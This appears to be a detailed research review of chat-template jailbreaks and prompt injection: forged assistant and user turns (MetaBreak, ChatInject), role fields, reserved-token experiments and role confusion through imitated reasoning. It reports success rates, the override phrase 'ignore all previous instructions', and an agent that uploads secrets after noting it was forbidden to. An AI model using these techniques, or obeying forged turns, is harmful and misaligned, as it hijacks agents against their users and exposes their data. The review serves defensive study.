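ChatBug's format mismatch did slightly worse than asking directly. Zhu and colleagues tested it through a raw completion interface, where no platform template could interfere, so the result reflects the models' own behavior. They suggest that more advanced models have been trained extensively on their chat format and no longer misread a request when the format is wrong.

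The overflow result, by contrast, shows that the wrapper stops the attack, but it doesn't show that newer models can resist a real prefill. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model continued directly from the supplied words. In the retest, the attacker's words were inside a user message and were followed by another assistant header. The last row of the table suggests that these four models could not resist a real prefill. It gives the result for an attack that makes the model's own output start affirmatively, which requires control of the machine running the model. That attack succeeded in 66.3 per cent of cases, and MetaBreak came within five points of that through an ordinary user message.

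Virtual Context had a clear advantage over plain requests on Phi-4 and a smaller one on Gemma-2. To find out why, the researchers read the responses to a sample of 44 requests. Phi-4 continued the forged reply in half of the cases, Qwen-2.5 in 9.1 per cent, and Llama-3.3 and Gemma-2 in none. Llama-3.3 usually solved the decoding exercise but then treated the affirmative opening as part of the question. Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 mostly failed the exercise.

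### What counts as a success

The baseline of 28 per cent for plain requests is higher than on AdvBench, where most models refused nearly everything. Much of the difference comes from the benchmark. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) gives equal weight to 44 potentially unsafe topics, with ten requests each. A request to draft a lease for a house in New Jersey, which falls under legal advice, counts as much as one for help with breaking into a computer system. Another is for a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. Without any attack, Llama-3.3 fulfilled every request about religion and 80 per cent of those about ethical beliefs. The dataset's maintainers, SORRY-Bench (2025), later removed a category on impersonation, partly because most models more or less comply with such requests.

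The requests that a model refuses when asked directly are therefore more informative. Assuming that MetaBreak also succeeds wherever a plain request does, it got answers to about 81 per cent of the requests that Llama-3.3 had refused, but only about 19 per cent of those that Qwen-2.5 had refused. This difference is not visible in the average of 62.0 per cent. MetaBreak stood out most on requests for false advertising, legal advice, infringement of intellectual property and explicit non-sexual content, while persuasive rewriting, a rival method, stood out most on system intrusion and fraud. Some successful attacks, such as getting a model to write a misleading laptop advertisement, do less damage than the phrase "attack success rate" suggests.

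A language model supplied by SORRY-Bench judged whether each response fulfilled or refused the request. Its developers used more than 7,000 human annotations to choose its design. Zhu and colleagues checked its labels by hand on 50 responses for each attack, half labelled as successes and half as failures. For MetaBreak, 84 per cent of the labelled successes were real, and 20 per cent of the labelled failures were actually successes. In some of these missed successes, the attacked model had given harmful content and then ended with a refusal or a warning.

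From these numbers the researchers conclude that the judge underestimates MetaBreak, since it missed more successes than it wrongly awarded. But the sample contained equal numbers of each label, while in the full test 62 per cent of responses had the label "success". With the proper weights, the estimate is

$$0.62 \times 0.84 + 0.38 \times 0.20 \approx 0.60$$

The judge's figure is therefore slightly too high, if anything, though 25 responses per label are too few to be sure. The same correction lowers Virtual Context from 34.7 to about 26 per cent and ChatBug's overflow from 29.0 to about 23 per cent, and MetaBreak still leads both.

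The researchers also examined 190 of MetaBreak's failures. Only 28.4 per cent were direct refusals. In 38.9 per cent, the model accepted the forged opening but continued it with harmless advice. When asked for tips on stalking a colleague, for example, one model wrote about respecting personal boundaries. In another 17.9 per cent, the model began a harmful answer and then changed course. The rest were successful attacks that the judge had missed. In most of these failures, then, the model accepted the forged turn, and some later safeguard prevented or cut short the harmful answer.

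The best evidence that the markers matter comes from the test that replaced every control token in the attack with a random ordinary token. The average success rate fell from 62.0 to 28.6 per cent, about the same as for plain requests, so the affirmative words alone were evidently not enough. However, a random token removes both the readable marker and its reserved id, so the test can't separate their effects. A look-alike marker might have kept some of the attack's effect.

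### Live chatbots and commercial interfaces

Zhu and colleagues then tried MetaBreak on Poe and HuggingChat, public sites that host models from several developers. A simple check indicated that neither site removed control tokens from users' messages. The researchers also attacked GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 through the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Both models were new at the time and have since had several successors.

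| Service | Model | Plain request (%) | MetaBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poe | Llama-3.1 405B | 13.6 | 94.1 |
| Poe | Qwen-2.5 72B | 21.4 | 50.7 |
| Poe | Gemma-2 27B | 14.3 | 47.5 |
| Poe | Phi-4 | 21.4 | 39.8 |
| HuggingChat | Llama-3.3 70B | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| OpenAI API | GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 55.5 |
| Anthropic API | Claude Opus 4 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

The researchers call these results consistent with those from their own server. This is true of Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, but on Phi-4 the rate fell from 69.8 to 39.8 per cent. The success rate for plain requests to Phi-4 fell too, so Poe may have used different settings or added safeguards of its own, but outsiders can't tell which.

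On Poe and HuggingChat, the researchers typed the markers of open-weight models and left out proprietary chatbots, whose templates are secret. On the two APIs, they used the role fields instead of typing markers, labelling the invented turns as the assistant's. The model receives the same arrangement either way, so a tokenizer that treats typed markers as ordinary text makes no difference when the role fields are used.

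Role fields also allow a simpler attack that uses a well-formed dialogue. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes a conversation with an invented assistant turn in its history. In that turn, the assistant appears to discuss the subject in general terms and offer more detail, and the user's next message accepts the offer. In a harmless version, the assistant would appear to have offered to add 2 and 2, and the user would say yes. The roles alternate as they do in training, so no second assistant header interferes.

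Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft tried this on 18 models with 11 tasks, making up to five attempts at each task and checking all outputs by hand. The two Llama-2 models resisted every task, while every other model complied with some of them, usually at the first attempt. OpenAI's o1 resisted five tasks, and both sizes of Llama-3.1 resisted none. One success in five attempts is a lenient standard, and the tasks ranged from making ricin to writing a foul-mouthed rant about inflation. Still, this is strong evidence that an invented history could weaken refusals in most models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5.

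Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, also put invented exchanges in the conversation history. They point out that a user in a chat window can forge the whole exchange by typing the markers and ending the message inside a new user turn, which the platform's template then completes correctly, though they ran their own experiments through APIs. One version of the attack imitates a prefill by placing the affirmative opening in an earlier assistant turn and asking the model to continue. With one attempt per AdvBench request and Llama Guard 2 as the judge, this version succeeded in 90.6 per cent of cases on Gemma-2 9B, 57.1 per cent on Llama-3 8B, 13.3 per cent on GPT-4o and none on Llama-3.1 8B.

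The attack on Llama-3 8B worked almost entirely because the researchers had also replaced the system message. When they left that out, the success rate fell from 57.1 to 1.0 per cent. On Gemma-2 9B, which has no system role, removing the equivalent text only lowered it from 90.6 to 86.9 per cent. An invented assistant turn is therefore enough to jailbreak some models, but it works on others only when the caller also controls the instructions that rank above the user's.

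Meng and colleagues give another reason to doubt that secret templates will protect a chatbot for long. Many companies build their products on an open-weight model, and changing its template afterwards can make it less helpful. When the researchers retrained Gemma-2 2B on 10,000 examples in Llama-3's format, its score on a helpfulness test fell from 41.2 to 28.8. Someone with more data and computing power might do better, but a small company would probably keep the public template, and its users could work out which one it was.

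### Proposed repairs

The obvious way to defend against typed markers is to stop them from reaching the model as control tokens. When Zhu and colleagues filtered all control tokens out of the user's message, MetaBreak's average success rate fell to 26.4 per cent, slightly below that of plain requests. Substituting particular ordinary tokens for the control tokens restored much of the effect. When a separate moderation model screened the input, a modified version of the attack still succeeded in 40.7 to 59.7 per cent of cases, depending on the moderator.

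The paper also proposes training models to reject the attack's typical patterns and having moderators look for them. It expresses little confidence in either, since attackers can change the patterns and the training may make a model less useful. It also rejects secrecy as a lasting defence, and recommends combining safeguards at the level of tokens, behaviour and context, but does not test this combination. Reviewers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which accepted the paper, criticized its discussion of mitigations as minimal, with little about how easily platforms could fix the problem or what that would cost. The paper does not mention notifying any of the companies whose services it attacked.

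Russinovich and Salem trace the problem with role fields to how chat APIs handle conversation history. The server usually keeps no record, so the developer's program sends the whole history with each request, and the provider trusts it. They propose that providers store the history or, to save on storage, attach a cryptographic signature to each conversation so the server can detect changes. Either measure would stop a caller from passing off invented text as the model's, but it would also stop developers from writing sample assistant turns to show a model what they want, unless the provider made an exception.

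Signatures do little to protect open-weight models. Russinovich and Salem suggest building the check into the model, but anyone who has the weights could bypass it or remove it with further training. The idea is more practical on a provider's servers. Anthropic already does something similar for one part of the conversation, by checking whether the model's thinking has been altered.

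## ChatInject and the same-bytes experiment: fake turns in tool output

A forged turn can also come from someone who never talks to the model. An agent is a model that calls tools, such as a web browser or a mail program, and acts on what they return. Each result enters the conversation's token stream in a turn with the tool role. Anyone who can put text in a web page, an email or the subject line of a bank transfer may therefore get that text into the stream.

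Since the agent would often carry out the same request for its user, the attacker mainly needs to borrow the user's authority. In the notation used for ChatBug, let $r_t$ be the tool role and $d$ the data that the tool returns. After the user's request, the model normally receives

$$b \oplus r_t \oplus d \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

Suppose that $d$ consists of some innocent text $t$, a forged boundary and an instruction $i$. The sequence becomes

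$$b \oplus r_t \oplus t \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_1 \oplus i \oplus e \oplus b \oplus r_2$$

In a harmless version, $t$ is a note about a delivery and $i$ is "What is 2 + 2?" The question now has the user's authority. The software's own end marker closes the forged user turn, and the assistant's turn follows as usual. If the template closes every turn with the same marker, the result is well formed, so the attacker avoids the second assistant header that hampered forged replies in chat messages.

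### ChatInject

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) measured how much more effective this disguise makes an injection. The attacker can change one tool result and knows neither the user's request nor the agent's instructions. The plain attack tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions, then gives the malicious instruction. The disguised attack uses the same words but puts the first part in a forged system turn and the second in a forged user turn.

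Chang and colleagues used two benchmarks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, each with one simulated tool result, and checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. About half the cases involve a directly harmful action, and the rest involve data theft. AgentDojo is more realistic, because the agent works through a task in several steps and an attack counts as successful only if it achieves its goal. They took 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, travel booking and the workplace chat program Slack.

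An attacker who plants text in advance can't hold a conversation with the agent, so the researchers also tried planting a fictitious conversation. Over seven turns, a user explains why the action the attacker wants is necessary, and an assistant agrees to do it. The researchers generated these dialogues with GPT-4.1 and checked them by hand. The table gives percentage success rates on AgentDojo for six open-weight models.

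| Model | Instruction, plain text | Instruction, forged turns | Dialogue, plain text | Dialogue, forged turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 17.5 | 54.8 | 60.9 | 80.5 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.3 | 51.4 | 3.6 | 55.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.0 | 17.2 | 1.8 | 11.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 17.5 | 48.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 13.9 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 23.7 | 24.7 |
| Average | 5.18 | 32.05 | 19.97 | 38.97 |

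On InjecAgent, forged turns raised the average attack success rate from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent for the bare instruction, and from 7.7 to 52.33 per cent for the dialogue. The same words succeeded more often in the template than in plain text on every model and both benchmarks, though on Grok-2 the template sometimes made almost no difference. Chang and colleagues point out that Grok-2's template has only weak markers between speakers.

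The dialogue was less reliable. It more than doubled the success rate of forged turns on GLM-4.5 but halved it on Kimi K2. On Qwen3, the dialogue in plain text succeeded more often than the bare instruction in forged turns.

Adding forged markers for the model's reasoning or tool calls further increased the attack's success rate on most models. On AgentDojo, the tool markers raised the rate against GLM-4.5 from 20.3 to 36.0 per cent but lowered it slightly against gpt-oss.

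A successful injection often leaves the user's own task undone. Qwen3 completed 80.7 per cent of users' tasks without an attack, 50.9 per cent with the plain injection and 28.3 per cent with forged turns. The agent's reply may also reveal the injection to the user. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested ChatInject against Llama-3.3 70B on InjecAgent's data-theft cases. It succeeded in 250 of 544 cases (45.96 per cent), the highest rate of any attack in the comparison. In all 250, the agent's final reply disclosed the injection, but only after the data had been stolen.

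*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker result for ChatInject. On AgentDojo, its version of ChatInject had an average success rate of 38.46 per cent, against 39.86 per cent for a plain-text injection, so imitating the chat template gave no advantage. Seven of the eight models tested were closed, with secret templates, which may explain the weaker result. Templates found by automated search averaged 79.76 per cent.

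Deng and colleagues also tested the attack on 942 commercial agents and report 70 vulnerabilities, which they say the vendors have confirmed. In one case, text in the comments of a public web page gave them control of a cloud desktop where an agent was summarizing the page. This suggests that some commercial agents do pass forged turns to a model, but one team's private testing can't establish how common they are.

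### Borrowing another model's template

Chang and colleagues also tried each model's template on the other models. On InjecAgent, these foreign templates mostly failed. GLM-4.5 followed 57.2 per cent of injections in its own template but at most 0.3 per cent in any other. Llama 4 followed half of the plain-text injections and fewer of those in a foreign template. On AgentDojo, foreign templates worked more often, especially those that resembled the target's own. Qwen3 followed 47.0 per cent of injections in Kimi K2's template, the most similar by the researchers' measure, and 19.2 per cent in Grok-2's, the least similar.

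Closed models were vulnerable to the templates of open ones. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss's template raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 per cent, and Grok-2's raised it on Grok-3 from 8.2 to 37.0. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, most templates did worse than plain text, and the best reached only 10.3 per cent. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent runs on can combine several templates, which worked better than plain text on all three models in the test. Edelman and colleagues have since got newer closed models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 5, to accept forged roles in tool output.

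Chang and colleagues infer that many closed models have templates like those of their open relatives. That is plausible, but the models may instead have recognized the markers as text. A marker from another developer's template normally has no reserved id in the target's vocabulary, so when it works, the model must be responding to its spelling. Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which showed the strongest transfer between open models, are a partial exception because their templates use the same spelling for the marker that closes a turn.

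### Defences that rely on the prompt or a detector

The researchers tried five defences on Qwen3 and Grok-3, three of which add text to the prompt. The first warns the model against instructions in tool output, including any in chat-template format. The second surrounds the output with delimiters and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The third repeats the user's request after the output. With each of these in place, forged turns still succeeded more often than the plain injection did with no defence. This is unsurprising if the model mistakes the attacker's text for the user's, because it would then not apply a warning about tool output to that text.

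The other two defences, an open classifier and the commercial product Lakera Guard, are separate detectors that screen tool output. Both lowered the success of every variant, but they also prevented a lot of legitimate work, because a single alarm removes the whole tool result and leaves the agent with nothing to continue from. The open classifier also raised many false alarms. Chang and colleagues report that attackers can evade filters that strip recognizable templates from tool output.

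### Same bytes, different ids

A forged marker has a visible spelling and may also have a reserved id, and ChatInject doesn't show which of them gives it authority. Chang and colleagues came closest to separating the two when they rewrote the templates in Unicode characters that look almost identical. Attack success fell from 54.8 to 17.5 per cent on Qwen3 and from 51.4 to 0.3 per cent on gpt-oss, exactly the same rates as for plain text. But the rewrite changed both the characters and the ids. They also ran all their models through hosted services, where outsiders can't see what the tokenizer does.

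In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues separated the two. The attacker decides which characters a tool result contains, but whoever runs the server decides how to encode them. A common serving program, vLLM, passes a typed marker to the model as its reserved id, even inside a tool result. The option split_special_tokens prevents this, although the team's census of popular tokenizers found that it misses many of the markers used for tools. The experiment compares four versions of each injection:

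- In the reserved version, the forged markers keep their reserved ids.
- In the split version, the same characters reach the model as ordinary tokens.
- In the matched version, the markers keep their reserved ids, but some ordinary words at the start of the tool result are broken into smaller pieces.
- In the plain-text version, labels in ordinary words replace the markers.

The first three decode to exactly the same bytes. The matched version is there because splitting the markers also lengthens the prompt, by between 7 and 33 tokens depending on the model. An unusual sequence of tokens can change a model's behaviour by itself, so the matched version adds just as many tokens without touching the markers. The difference in success is what Zhan and colleagues call the identity gap:

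$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{split})$$

For each model, the forged text was the same in every case. It closed the tool's turn, gave the attacker's instruction in a system turn and then reopened a user turn.

On Llama-3.1 8B, with InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, the reserved version succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time and the matched version 97.8 per cent, so the extra tokens reduced the attack's success rate by only 0.4 points. The split version succeeded 39.7 per cent of the time. The published gap between the matched and split versions is 58.2 points rather than 58.1, presumably because it was computed before rounding. Plain text succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time, so an attacker would have done better to write "System:" in ordinary words than to use the markers without their reserved ids.

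The table gives the full results in per cent, with the gap in percentage points. Each row covers 400 cases, with results averaged over three to five runs.

| Model | Attack | Plain text | Split | Matched | Reserved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | direct harm | 51.6 | 39.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | data theft | 53.4 | 49.1 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0 | 11.1 | 71.1 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
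| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 8.0 | 27.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | direct harm | 31.1 | 26.2 | 84.8 | 85.0 | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | data theft | 57.8 | 39.3 | 78.6 | 76.9 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4 | 75.3 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 41.6 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.5 |

On three of the four model families, the reserved ids accounted for most of the attack's success. The spelling alone helped only on GLM-4.5, where split markers beat plain text by 11 to 19 points. In ChatInject, Chang and colleagues reached 57.3 per cent on a hosted GLM-4.5 with forged turns, far above the rates for split markers, so the hosting company's tokenizer was probably turning typed markers into reserved ids. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different wording.

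Zhan and colleagues accept a gap only if it is statistically significant in every run. Every row meets this standard except data theft on Qwen3-8B. They repeated most of the tests on other samples of cases and also ran four models on a second inference engine, with similar results.

One control did reduce the direct-harm gap on Llama-3.1, from 58.2 to 44.1 points. In that control, the extra tokens came immediately after the first forged marker instead of at the start of the tool result. Some of the original gap may therefore come from disturbing the text around the marker, but most of it remains.

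### Qwen3-8B reads the text instead

On Qwen3-8B, the spelling of the marker mattered far more than its id. Split markers raised the success rate on direct harm by 55 points over plain text, while the reserved ids added only 8.1 points. Capitalizing the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B but changed it by less than ten points on every other model.

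Qwen3 normally writes out its reasoning before it acts, unless a template setting turns this off. When Zhan and colleagues turned it off, the gap in direct-harm success between reserved ids and split markers grew from 8.1 to 49.8 points. Success with split markers fell from 75.3 to 35.8 per cent, but success with reserved ids rose slightly, so the model hadn't become worse at following injections in general. In a run that compared both settings directly, the share of replies with no tool call rose from 25 to 64 per cent for split markers.

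The researchers' explanation is that a reserved marker acts on the model directly, whereas with split markers the model has to work out from the text that a new turn has begun. The results on the larger Qwen3-32B fit this, though less strongly, since turning off its reasoning increased the gap from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5 the gap hardly changed, but split markers succeeded there only about 12 per cent of the time even with reasoning on, so their success rate had little room to fall. These results are awkward for the hope that reasoning makes agents safer, because here it helped the model fall for a forged turn that it would otherwise have missed.

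The 8.1-point gap on Qwen3-8B changed with the forged text. It was 18.8 points when the text ended with a fake start to the assistant's reply. It disappeared when a fake assistant turn reported that the tool call had succeeded and a user turn then gave the instruction, with every version succeeding about 94 per cent of the time. On Llama-3.1, the same two texts gave gaps of 61.5 and 54.6 points, close to that model's original gap.

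### Replacing the vector at the marker

A reserved id only selects a row in the model's embedding table. To test whether the vector in that row gives the marker its authority, Zhan and colleagues kept the reserved token sequence and changed only the vectors at the marker positions. They tried three replacements: the average of the vectors of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker, the vector of the ordinary token whose vector is closest to the marker's, and the vector of an unrelated control token. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, on all 510 direct-harm cases.

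| Input at the marker | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reserved vector | 98.2 | 84.1 |
| Split into ordinary tokens | 39.8 | 78.2 |
| Average of the pieces' vectors | 58.4 | 76.9 |
| Closest ordinary token's vector | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Another control token's vector | 96.1 | 86.9 |

On Llama-3.1, the closest ordinary vector fully restored the attack, although its token has no role in the template. The attack therefore works without the marker's particular id or spelling. An unrelated control token worked nearly as well on both models, which suggests that they respond to control tokens as a class more than to one specific boundary marker. On Qwen3-8B, the reserved and split versions differ by only about six points, so there is little difference to explain.

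The experiment didn't include the vector of a random ordinary token as a control, so it can't rule out that any single vector in that position would have worked on Llama-3.1, as long as it wasn't an average. MetaBreak's results make this unlikely, since replacing the markers with random ordinary tokens removed most of that attack's effect on the related Llama-3.3 70B. Closeness to the control tokens therefore probably matters, at least for Llama models.

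An attacker sends characters and can't edit vectors, so the replacement itself is not an attack. But an attacker could type the closest ordinary token, and Zhan and colleagues found that attackers who search can recover most of the effect lost when the markers are split.

### What instruction tuning adds

Base models don't reliably end their turns, so Zhan and colleagues couldn't count successful attacks on them. They instead compared base and instruction-tuned models using logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. They read the logits after supplying the beginning of a tool call. The table shows how much more the logits favoured the attacker in the matched version than in the split version, averaged over 200 cases.

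| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 | +7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 | +1.14 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | −2.60 | +0.33 | +2.92 |

None of the three base models clearly favoured the reserved markers, and two slightly favoured the alternative. After tuning, all three favoured the reserved markers. The penalty from the extra tokens didn't change significantly, so greater sensitivity to odd tokenization doesn't explain the shift.

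The direction of the change is good evidence that instruction tuning creates the preference, but its size is hard to interpret. Tuned Seed-OSS has a smaller score than tuned Qwen3-8B, yet its gap in actual attacks was about seven times as large, possibly because the researchers began the tool call in Qwen3's format for every model, although Seed-OSS normally uses another. More importantly, supplying the beginning of a tool call skips the model's decision whether to make one. When split markers failed on Qwen3-8B, the model nearly always replied without a tool call, which this measure can't detect.

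### Complete tasks on AgentDojo

InjecAgent ends with the model's next tool call. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts through a whole task by running 409 pairs of user task and attack from AgentDojo on the two Qwen3 models. The gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B (95 per cent interval 7.5 to 13.1) and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B (4.7 to 9.1).

These gaps are smaller than Llama-3.1's 58 points, but they come from the family that depended least on reserved ids. Qwen3-8B's gap of 10.3 points is slightly larger than its gap on InjecAgent. Attacks also succeed less often on AgentDojo, which limits how large a gap can be. In a second set of tasks, Llama-3.1 followed injections in 19.1 per cent of the banking cases with the matched version and 6.7 per cent with the split version. That 12.4-point drop is about two thirds of the successful attacks. On travel tasks, Qwen3-8B's rate fell from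 30.2 per cent with the matched version to 4.7 per cent with the split version.

The second set also included Seed-OSS and covered ten combinations of model and task type. The gap was positive in all ten, and in six of them it was significant in every run. The effect therefore also appears in complete tasks, but its size varies widely between task types.

### The dispute with Deng and colleagues

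Earlier in 2026, Deng and colleagues had made almost the same comparison and found no effect. They took cases in which their attack succeeded on Qwen3-8B but a plain-text injection failed, and split each role marker into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell from 100.00 to 99.99 per cent. Removing the brackets from the markers lowered it to 0.05 per cent. They concluded that the attack needs text shaped like a tag but not specific special tokens.

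Zhan and colleagues reply that this measurement was at its ceiling. They reconstructed it on their own data, again by supplying the beginning of a tool call and reading the probability of the attacker's tool. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into characters lowered that probability only from 99.998 to 99.860 per cent, but it lowered the attack's success by 54 points when the model could respond freely. On Llama-3.1, the same change lowered the probability from 95.52 to 55.72 per cent.

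The reply shows that Deng and colleagues' result on Qwen3-8B doesn't hold for language models in general, because Llama-3.1 loses 40 points on the same kind of measurement. It also shows that a probability can be near 100 per cent even when the model's behaviour has changed a lot. This is probably because, as in the comparison with base models, the attacker's tool is the obvious choice once a tool call has begun, but the model might not have begun one.

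Whether this happened in the original study is less clear. Deng and colleagues describe their measure in two ways, as the probability of the target tool call and as the probability of the token that opens a tool call. If they used the second, they did measure whether the model would begin a call, and the reconstruction tests something else. They also used a template optimized by automated search, which Zhan and colleagues didn't run. One of Zhan and colleagues' own alternative texts also showed no gap on Qwen3-8B, so the original null result could be genuine for the optimized template.

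The 54 points also overstate how much the reserved ids matter on Qwen3-8B. In an experiment that included both ways of splitting, breaking the markers into their usual ordinary tokens lowered the attack's success rate by only 7.5 points. Breaking them into single characters lowered it by a further 46.6 points. Neither version has a reserved id, so most of the loss must come from the model having trouble reading markers spelled out one character at a time. The paper that disputes Deng and colleagues' result therefore provides the best evidence that, for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning on, they were largely right to attribute the attack's success to the markers' text.

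## Role confusion: text that only looks like another speaker

A forged turn can succeed even when none of its markers reaches the model as a reserved id. On Qwen3-8B, splitting the markers into ordinary tokens reduced the attack's success by only about eight points, and some closed models followed injections written in the templates of open models. These models must have another way to identify the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, March 2026) argues that they rely mainly on style. A casual question sounds like a user, and clipped notes about what the user wants sound like a model's private reasoning. The paper calls it role confusion when untrusted text resembles a more trusted role and gains that role's authority.

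### Imitated reasoning

Training teaches reasoning models to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested whether a user could write that reasoning for the model. For each harmful request, a second language model imitated the target's reasoning style, citing an invented policy and concluding that the request was allowed. The user's message combined the request with this passage. For a harmless example, a user might ask "What is 2 + 2?" and add a few clipped lines of reasoning, concluding that policy permits sums. Such a message contains no forged markers, and the template correctly labels all of it as the user's.

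The researchers tested this on six OpenAI models, using the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded in at most 4 per cent of cases, though the figures for standard jailbreaks come from OpenAI's model cards. Imitated reasoning succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and in 17 to 52 per cent on the three sizes of GPT-5, with an average of 60 per cent across the six models. The attack also worked on GLM-4.6 (92 per cent), Kimi K2 (84) and MiniMax-M2 (74). All of these models now have successors, and Ye and colleagues expect further safety training to teach models to spot this particular pattern.

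They also hid instructions in 100 web pages that an agent had to summarize. The instructions told the agent to upload a file of secrets. Without imitated reasoning, the agent tried to do so in 0 to 2 per cent of cases, except on gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26 per cent. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56 and 70 per cent on every model. In the transcript included in the paper, the user had warned the agent about malicious commands in the page. The agent noted that it was not allowed to upload secrets, then uploaded them.

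If a model read the passage as an argument from the user, a bad argument should fail. To test this, the researchers replaced the invented policies with absurd ones, such as a rule that allows the request because the user is wearing a green shirt. These succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the plausible ones. Next they had a language model rewrite each passage in ordinary prose while keeping its argument. The average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent, and it fell on every model. Success therefore depended far more on the style of the passage than on the quality of its argument.

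This doesn't show that the models mistook who wrote the text, because clipped, official-sounding notes might just be an unusually effective wording for a jailbreak. To find out, the researchers examined the models' internals.

### Measuring the perceived role

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one fact from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes for each token. To train theirs, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the text was the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. In ordinary conversations, users' messages have users' markers and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could learn from either the markers or the style. For any token, the trained probe gives the probability that the model represents it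 as belonging to each role.

They applied the probes to gpt-oss-20b as it processed a conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the tokens of the model's reasoning scored an average of 85 per cent as reasoning. When they removed every marker, the score was still 83 per cent. When they put the whole conversation inside a single user turn, the score was 85 per cent, and the same tokens scored only 2 per cent as user text. Results were similar for 200 real conversations on four open-weight models. Users' messages placed inside a tool turn scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text and never more than 20 per cent as tool output.

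On gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages had an average reasoning score of 79 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the model's real reasoning in the same test. Rewriting them in ordinary prose lowered the score to 29 per cent. When the researchers sorted all 626 attempts, in both styles, by this score, 9 per cent succeeded in the lowest group and 90 per cent in the highest. They also removed features of the forged passages' style one at a time.

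| Change to the forged passage | Reasoning score (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 61 |
| "We" and "us" replaced | 75 | 58 |
| Most typical word pair replaced | 65 | 42 |
| Five most typical word pairs replaced | 60 | 42 |
| Clipped syntax turned into standard prose | 42 | 26 |
| All style features removed | 20 | 10 |

The score and the success rate fall together, and replacing just one common pair of words lowered success by 19 points. The 61 per cent in the top row is puzzling, because the paper gives these figures for gpt-oss-20b, and the same attack succeeded on that model more than 80 per cent of the time in the main test.

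Besides style, the text around a command can affect which speaker the model takes it to come from. In another experiment on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers placed the same malicious command in 212 different framings. Some stated in plain words who was speaking, some used headers from other models' templates and some were meaningless. Framings that named the user made up 24 per cent of the set but all of the top 5 per cent by user score. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest user scores to 70 per cent in the group with the highest. The link remained in a regression that controlled for the named role, where a user score ten percentage points higher went with odds of success about 1.8 times as high.

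The experiments leave little doubt that changing the style changes the outcome. It is less certain that the probe's score measures the internal step linking the two, because the researchers changed the models' inputs but not their activations. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether it would follow the system's instruction or a conflicting one from the user, then shifted the model's activations along the direction each probe had found. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system from 13.2 to only 15.6 per cent. Another direction, which separated them less well, raised it to 53.0 per cent. A probe can therefore be accurate and still measure something that has little influence on behaviour. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) reused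 the role probes on Qwen and Gemma models in an exploratory test, also with mixed results.

### The same task from a real and a forged user

In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues combined both kinds of imitation in injections that sounded like a user and contained look-alike markers. The forged text, placed in a tool result, continued the conversation with a fake assistant reply and a fake user request. It ended with a fake tool result so that the real marker closing the tool's turn still fit.

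They tested six closed models on more than 100 random pairs of tasks each from AgentDojo's workspace set. In the control condition, the real user asked for the first task and, once it was done, for the attacker's task. In the injection condition, the user asked only for the first task and a forged user turn asked for the other. The ratio of the two success rates shows how much of the user's authority the forged turn obtained:

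$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{success rate when the forged turn asks}}{\text{success rate when the real user asks}}$$

| Model | Real user asks (%) | Forged turn asks (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 103.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 | 92.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 | 65.9 |
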